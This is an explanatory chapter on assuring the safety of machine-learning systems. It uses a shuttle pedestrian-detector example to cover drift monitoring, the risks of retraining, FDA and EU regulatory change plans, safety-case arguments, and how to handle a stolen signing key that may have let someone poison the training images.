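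The projected miss rate is therefore a better alarm, and the team can recalculate it each week from the latest share of each condition. The team might investigate when the rate reaches 0.34%, which corresponds to a night share of about 14%, and restrict service before it reaches 0.4%. Because a test only estimates the miss rate in each condition, a cautious team would use the upper confidence limits. The PSI is still useful for factors whose effect on safety the team hasn't measured.

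### A sepsis model in the pandemic

Hospital data drifted abruptly in the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 arrived. In a 2021 research letter, Andrew Wong and colleagues counted the alerts from Epic's original sepsis model in 24 American hospitals during this period. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

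A hospital can count alerts without knowing patients' diagnoses, so it could have seen the increase within days, but the count alone could not explain it. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis and hospitals had postponed routine operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. Still, staff had far more alerts to deal with when the pandemic was already straining them, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

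### What to do after an alarm

An alarm should start a procedure that the team has agreed in advance:

1. Restrict operation to conditions in which the projected risk is acceptable.
2. Investigate the cause.
3. Collect and label new data.
4. Retrain the model, if the cause calls for it.
5. Retest it on old and new conditions.
6. Release it in stages, or roll back.

For the shuttle, the first step is to cancel the added evening runs the same day. This is the right response whether the cause is drift or an attack, so it needn't wait for the investigation.

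Investigators should check for measurement faults before concluding that the operating environment has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that runs credit checks on everyone for marketing purposes. A model that counts recent checks as a sign of risk will then rate every customer as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Similarly, a batch of replacement cameras with darker settings could make day look like dusk. The team should fix the cameras rather than retrain the detector, because a detector adapted to the fault would fail again after the next repair.

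If the change is real, the shuttles can collect the missing data themselves. Reis and colleagues describe triggers that a vehicle can use while driving to choose what to record. Some respond to a signal such as hard braking or to an object in the image such as a wheelchair. Others use shadow mode, in which software runs on live data without controlling the vehicle and records cases where expected and observed behaviour differ. Others compare each scene with the existing dataset and keep those that would fill a gap.

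None of these triggers is certain to record a person the detector missed, so the team should also save scenes where the lidar registers an obstacle and the detector reports nothing, as well as a random sample of all scenes. Only the random sample can give a fair estimate of the miss rate, because the triggers are designed to select unusual scenes.

To keep its miss rate within 0.4% on the new mix, the new model must miss no more than about 0.97% of people at night, if its miss rates by day and at dusk stay the same. A test on 310 independent night encounters without a miss would support the claim that it meets this limit, though a larger test that allows for a few misses would be less likely to reject a good model by chance.

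Cancelling the evening runs slows the collection of night-time encounters. If 10% of 500 encounters a month happen at night, collecting 310 would take about six months. The operator could collect them faster by running the evening service without passengers and with an attentive driver at the controls.

The retrained detector can first run in shadow mode, then control one shuttle, then all 12. The previous approved version stays ready throughout. That version has a known weakness at night, so rolling back to it also requires reinstating the ban on extra evening runs.

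### How retraining can do harm

Regular retraining on current data is among NSA's remedies for drift, but a newer model isn't necessarily a safer one.

A model can influence the data that later trains it. If the team saved labelling costs by treating every scene without a detection as empty, scenes where the detector missed a person would be labelled as empty streets, and retraining on them would reinforce the mistake. Decisions based on a model can also distort the records less obviously. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis, and alerts lead doctors to treat 40 of them early enough to prevent it. The records show no sepsis in those 40, so a model retrained on the records would learn that their warning signs were harmless. A bank's records have a similar gap, because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

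Retraining can also make a model worse at what it learned earlier. Suppose the team trains the detector further on night images alone. Its night miss rate falls from 1.5% to 0.8%, but its daytime rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. On the new mix, the overall rate is 0.55%, hardly better than the 0.56% before. If the operator later returned to the old mix, the rate would be 0.49%, compared with 0.28% for the old model. Mixing the earlier training images with the new ones reduces this effect. The team should also require the new model to match the old one in each of the 54 combinations.

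Attackers can also poison a model through feedback from use. NSA calls for verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and for the same security standards as for the original training data. Teams may be tempted to skip the intake procedure during an emergency retraining, which gives attackers an opportunity. If someone has caused the drift to trigger retraining, the new images may be poisoned.

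Finally, evidence about the old model doesn't automatically apply to the new one, which is why the sixth principle of the Safety-Critical Systems Club covers every change. The team has to repeat its tests, and some of the less obvious evidence expires too:

- The lidar controller's 97.5% refers to people whom the old detector missed. The new detector may miss different people, such as those whom the lidar also has trouble registering.
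- A monitor that compares images with the model's internal representation of the training data needs new reference values.
- The per-condition miss rates behind the drift alarm belong to the old model.

A team that retrains every week would have to repeat this work every week. It is usually better to retrain less often, and leave time for a full test, when a miss can kill someone and the operator can restrict service in the meantime.

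### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to update an approved model. According to *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for overseeing medical AI after approval, manufacturers generally lock their models once a device is on the market, and any later change requires controlled validation and regulatory assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for some changes before making them. The current rules of thumb are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August 2025. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. The plan has three parts:

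- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them. The December 2024 edition, which FDA issued under the same title, divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

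The guidance is a set of recommendations, so manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still need a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for a device to learn by itself, for new intended uses or for unrestricted replacement of the model.

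The FDA's rules don't apply to shuttles, but the team could write a plan in the same form. It might permit retraining on new images from the same camera and route, as long as the new detector passes in all 54 combinations and the projected miss rate stays below 0.4%. A different camera, a higher top speed or a route in another city would fall outside the plan and need a new safety assessment.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on a locked test set with no patients in common with the training data. Its developers also had to show that it was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients. But a non-inferiority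 test normally tolerates a small decline, and these declines can add up over successive updates, so a plan should also compare every version with the original in each subgroup.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research that found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). In 72% of the 43 plans, the researchers found all four elements they looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. They concluded that there must be barriers nobody has yet identified. Manufacturers may find it hard to describe a change before they know how their data will drift.

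The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined the change during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed that definition must be. Medical regulators have also begun to coordinate through their international forum, IMDRF, which finalised *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) in August 2026, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

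A change plan helps only if someone notices that a change is needed. *AEGIS* warns that FDA's adverse-event database can't capture a gradual decline in a model's performance, because that isn't a reportable event. By June 2026, FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. In August, FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market.

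## Judging whether the evidence is enough

Suppose the shuttle's operator wants to lift its ban on driving on foggy nights. The team gives its data requirements, records and test results to an assessor from outside the project, who has to decide whether they support the change. The separate test team filmed the required encounters with wheelchair users at night, but it used fog machines for all of them because real fog came on only a few nights.

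### From claims to evidence

A safety case combines test results with an explanation of what each result is supposed to prove. Paterson and colleagues set theirs out in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram. It starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a piece of evidence, such as a test report, supports each one. Other boxes record the assumptions and the context, and the argument is valid only while those remain true. For example, if the context gives a top speed of 18 km/h, the argument is no longer valid once an operator raises that speed.

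AMLAS provides a template for each stage of development, and the team fills in its own details. In the template for data, the broad claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. Two narrower claims support it: that the data requirements make it possible to develop a safe enough model, and that the data meets them. The second divides again into relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For the shuttle, the argument might look like this:

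| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data is sufficient for a detector on the current route, in all 54 combinations, at up to 18 km/h. | Claims 2 and 3 |
| 2 | The six data requirements make a safe enough detector possible. | The derivation from the hazard, with an outside engineer's review |
| 3 | The data meets the requirements. | Claims 4 to 8 |
| 4 | Relevance: the images resemble those that the shuttle will record. | Camera records for every image; **weakest link: one engineer's opinion that machine-made fog looks like real fog** |
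| 5 | Completeness: the test data has at least 300 encounters in each combination. | A count for each combination |
| 6 | Balance: each combination makes up at least 1% of the training encounters. | A count for each combination |
| 7 | Accuracy: the labels are right. | 54 checks of 200 labels each, with no more than four errors in any |
| 8 | Separation, age and origin: no street is in both the development data and the test data, no test image is too old, and every image has a known source. | A comparison of GPS positions; the ledger |

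Claims 4 to 8 must all be true for claim 3 to hold. If the assessor gives each a 95% chance, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. When one claim is much weaker than the rest, extra evidence for the others hardly helps. If the assessor gives the fog claim 60% and the other four 99% each, the chance that all five are true is 58%, and certainty about the other four would raise it only to 60%.

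Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. Their data template has no branch for claim 8. AMLAS covers independent testing in another template, but a team that only filled in the blanks could overlook the age of its images.

Claim 2 is hard to support for any learned component, and Paterson and colleagues list how to justify such requirements among their open questions. The 1% minimum share, for example, is only a reasoned starting point, so the safety case also needs an argument about how the finished detector performed in tests.

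### Matching the rigour to the risk

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's principle of matching confidence to risk applies to assessors too. An assessor who demanded the same proof for all data would use up the budget on data that can't hurt anyone.

The lidar controller shows how much the contribution can vary. Without it, the detector could miss at most 0.01% of encounters, and the team would have to test it on about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Adding the controller raises that limit to 0.4%, which reduces the number of encounters needed to about 750.

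But safety now depends more on the lidar, so the claim that it stops the shuttle for 97.5% of the people the detector misses needs more scrutiny. To support that figure, the team needs about 120 encounters in which the detector misses a person, with no lidar failures among them. At a miss rate of 0.4%, finding them would take 30,000 ordinary encounters, so the team saves no testing unless it can stage scenes in which the detector is known to miss people. The assessor should then ask whether the staged scenes resemble the misses that happen on the route.

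Rigour also applies to the tools that produce the evidence, and the club requires these tools to be trusted. If the program that counts encounters has a bug that makes it count each one ten times, a combination with 30 encounters will appear to have 300. For a combination that contributes heavily to the risk, the assessor could ask someone to count the encounters by hand.

### What the law and sector rules require

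The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its data duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards still aren't ready. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), providers who follow the standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties.

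The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 10* covers training, validation and test data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for its intended purpose. It must also reflect the place and setting of use. Providers have to deal with:

- the origin of the data and how they collected it
- preparation, such as labelling and cleaning
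- assumptions about what the data measures and represents
- biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights
- gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to close them

The article sets no numerical limits. A team following it would have to state its assumption about machine-made fog, but would still be choosing the limit of four wrong labels in 200 itself.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to fool the model. A provider with a well-balanced dataset could therefore meet Article 10 and still fail Article 15 because strangers could edit the data.

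The two articles reach different products by different routes:

| System | Rules on its data | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment or critical infrastructure | Articles 10 and 15 | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and toys | Articles 10 and 15, possibly with exceptions | Binding from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | New requirements under the EU's Machinery Regulation | Due by 2 August 2028 |
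| AI in aircraft | Aviation law, with AI guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA | The law is binding; the AI guidance is not |

A new paragraph in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act allows limits on specific duties where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details, so a manufacturer of medical devices can't yet be sure which parts of Article 10 will apply in 2028.

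*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the duties for machinery as moved rather than dropped. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) says the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on data governance. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle avoid a second conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The AI Act leaves road vehicles, like aircraft, mainly to their own laws. Articles 10 and 15 would therefore probably not bind the operator directly if it ran the shuttle on public roads in the EU. The assessor could still use them as a checklist.

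EASA issued a concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and a formal proposal in November 2025. The concept paper asks applicants to define the operating domain, set data quality requirements and show that the data is complete and representative. Even after adoption, EASA's "acceptable means of compliance" are not binding, because an applicant may show compliance in another way.

ISO/TS 24971-2, the guidance on machine learning in medical devices, is also voluntary. The final draft (ISO, 2025) leaves the requirements of ISO 14971, the risk-management standard, unchanged. It says developers should set acceptance criteria at the start of a project. Voting on the draft closed on 20 November 2025, and a standards catalogue then listed it as under publication.

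The fact that a product is legally on sale doesn't prove that anyone has checked its data against Article 10. As Legal 500 notes, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities.

### When a security finding reopens the case

Suppose the film company delivered the 12,000 images of wheelchair users on 3 February and 3,000 images of the same streets without people on 2 April. At the end of April, it reports that a thief copied its signing key on 10 March. Its IT staff issue a new key and close the incident. The shuttle's safety case is still affected, because the team had relied on the signatures as evidence that nobody had altered the images in transit.

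The team should start with that evidence and work up through the claims that depend on it:

1. It finds every file signed with the stolen key. The dates inside the signatures don't help, because the thief can backdate them.
2. It checks the first delivery against its own ledger, which has held the manifest's hash since 3 February. If the files still match, the theft doesn't affect them.
3. It asks the company for the unprocessed originals of the second delivery, repeats the processing and compares hashes. The originals must come from storage that the thief couldn't reach.
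4. Until that check succeeds, it treats the claims about relevance, balance, accuracy and origin as unsupported for the second delivery, and withdraws any detector trained on it.

The fourth step is necessary even when test results are good, because the tests may not contain the thief's trigger. If the detector misses everyone with the patterned umbrella and the lidar stops the shuttle for 97.5% of them, the shuttle has a 2.5% chance of failing to detect such a person. That is 250 times the limit in the safety requirement, and an attacker can choose when to use the umbrella.

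Separate rules for safety and security make such a link easy to miss. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an advisory guidance note for ships, leaves cybersecurity to another rulebook. An assessor with separate safety and security files should check that each piece of safety evidence names the keys, accounts and servers it depends on. If the film company reports that its signing key has been stolen, someone can then search the safety case for the evidence that depends on that key.

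### Signs of a weak file

A weak evidence file often describes an activity without its result. In Paterson and colleagues' illustrative example, trained staff label the images and someone checks a random sample, but the text gives no error rate. An assessor of a real system should ask how many labels the team checked, how it chose them and how many were wrong.

Dates can reveal tests that the team chose after seeing the results. Suppose a detector falls just short of its target, and any one test has a 5% chance of passing it by luck. A team that tries ten independent tests has about a 40% chance of at least one pass, and may report only that one. The assessor can compare the date of the test plan in the ledger with the date of the first result, and ask to see every run in the test log.

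The file should pair each supplier's statement with a result from the team's own checks. If it contains only the film company's letter claiming that 0.5% of its labels are wrong, the team has no evidence of its own. The assessor can also pick 20 images at random and trace each one back to its camera, labeller and ledger entry. If 10% of the records are broken, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

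The file should name someone who decides what to recheck after a change. Without that person, a report of a new hazard may stay in a support inbox. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer in which a new hazard emerged during deployment. The model could classify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, and this discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

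A file that shows every requirement as met is also suspect, because a project with 54 combinations and real weather will almost certainly have some shortfalls. The Safety-Critical Systems Club requires teams to identify the requirements they have met only partly or not at all, justify the shortfalls, and document the remaining risks.

### Evidence that covers only part of the life cycle

In their November 2026 review of 27 studies, Gopinath and colleagues divided the life of data into five stages: requirements, collection, preparation, training and operation. No study covered all five, or linked early evidence to training controls, responses in operation and later corrections. Eleven dealt with runtime monitoring, but only three with the integrity of training data or model updates, and one with defining data requirements and checking evidence against them.

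Some of the studies reduce data quality to a single score, which a supplier might offer in place of separate evidence. In one experiment, one such score fell as prediction errors rose, with a correlation of −0.95. The researchers had added noise to the data themselves, so the result doesn't show that the score would detect a missing group of people or a careful attacker.

One author selected and coded the review's studies, and nobody independently repeated that work. The search required words such as "trustworthy", so it could have missed safety cases that don't use them. SMIRK, which isn't among the review's 27 studies, has a safety case that runs from hazards to tests, although the tests were only in a simulator and the case doesn't cover security. Paterson and colleagues cite a full application of AMLAS to a wildfire alert system. The review therefore shows that research on data quality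 rarely joins up the evidence, but not that it can't be done.

Good results at each stage are therefore not enough, so the shuttle's assessor should follow one hazard through the whole file, from the requirement for foggy nights to the images, labels, tests, the visibility limit in operation and the plan for retraining.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage it, because the people writing them set out to show that a system is safe. She wanted analysts to try to show that it is unsafe.

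The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her criticism. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

A reviewer's formal independence is weak evidence that a safety case has been properly checked. Defenders of safety cases argue that an independent reviewer can catch what the authors overlook, but Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's independent adviser had failed to read the reports it was supposed to check. An assessor can test reviewers by planting known errors in a copy of the file. If they find only 12 of 20, they have probably missed many of the real errors too.

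Another reply is to include the doubts in the argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call such doubts "defeaters" and want authors to record each one with its answer. This makes contrary evidence harder to ignore, but authors may choose objections they can easily answer. Someone else should write the objections, preferably someone who gains nothing from the system's approval.

It is hard to say how well these remedies work. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies, which they expect to give qualitative insights. Such studies can show whether a method is practical and its arguments are clear, but not whether it prevents accidents.

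The criticism is right about how people write safety cases, but it is a poor reason to abandon them. A team that only filled in a checklist could be just as biased, and an outsider would find it harder to see where its reasoning failed. The shuttle's table at least shows that the request to drive on foggy nights depends on one engineer's opinion.

A critic of that request might object that the detector has learned to find people in machine-made fog and will miss them in real fog. The test team could check this by filming 60 encounters with wheelchair users on the next foggy nights. That is too few to confirm a success rate of 90%, since even 57 successes would give a 95% interval that reaches down to about 86%. But it is enough to reveal a large drop. If the detector succeeded in only 42 of the 60, the upper end of the interval would be about 80%, and the assessor should refuse the request.
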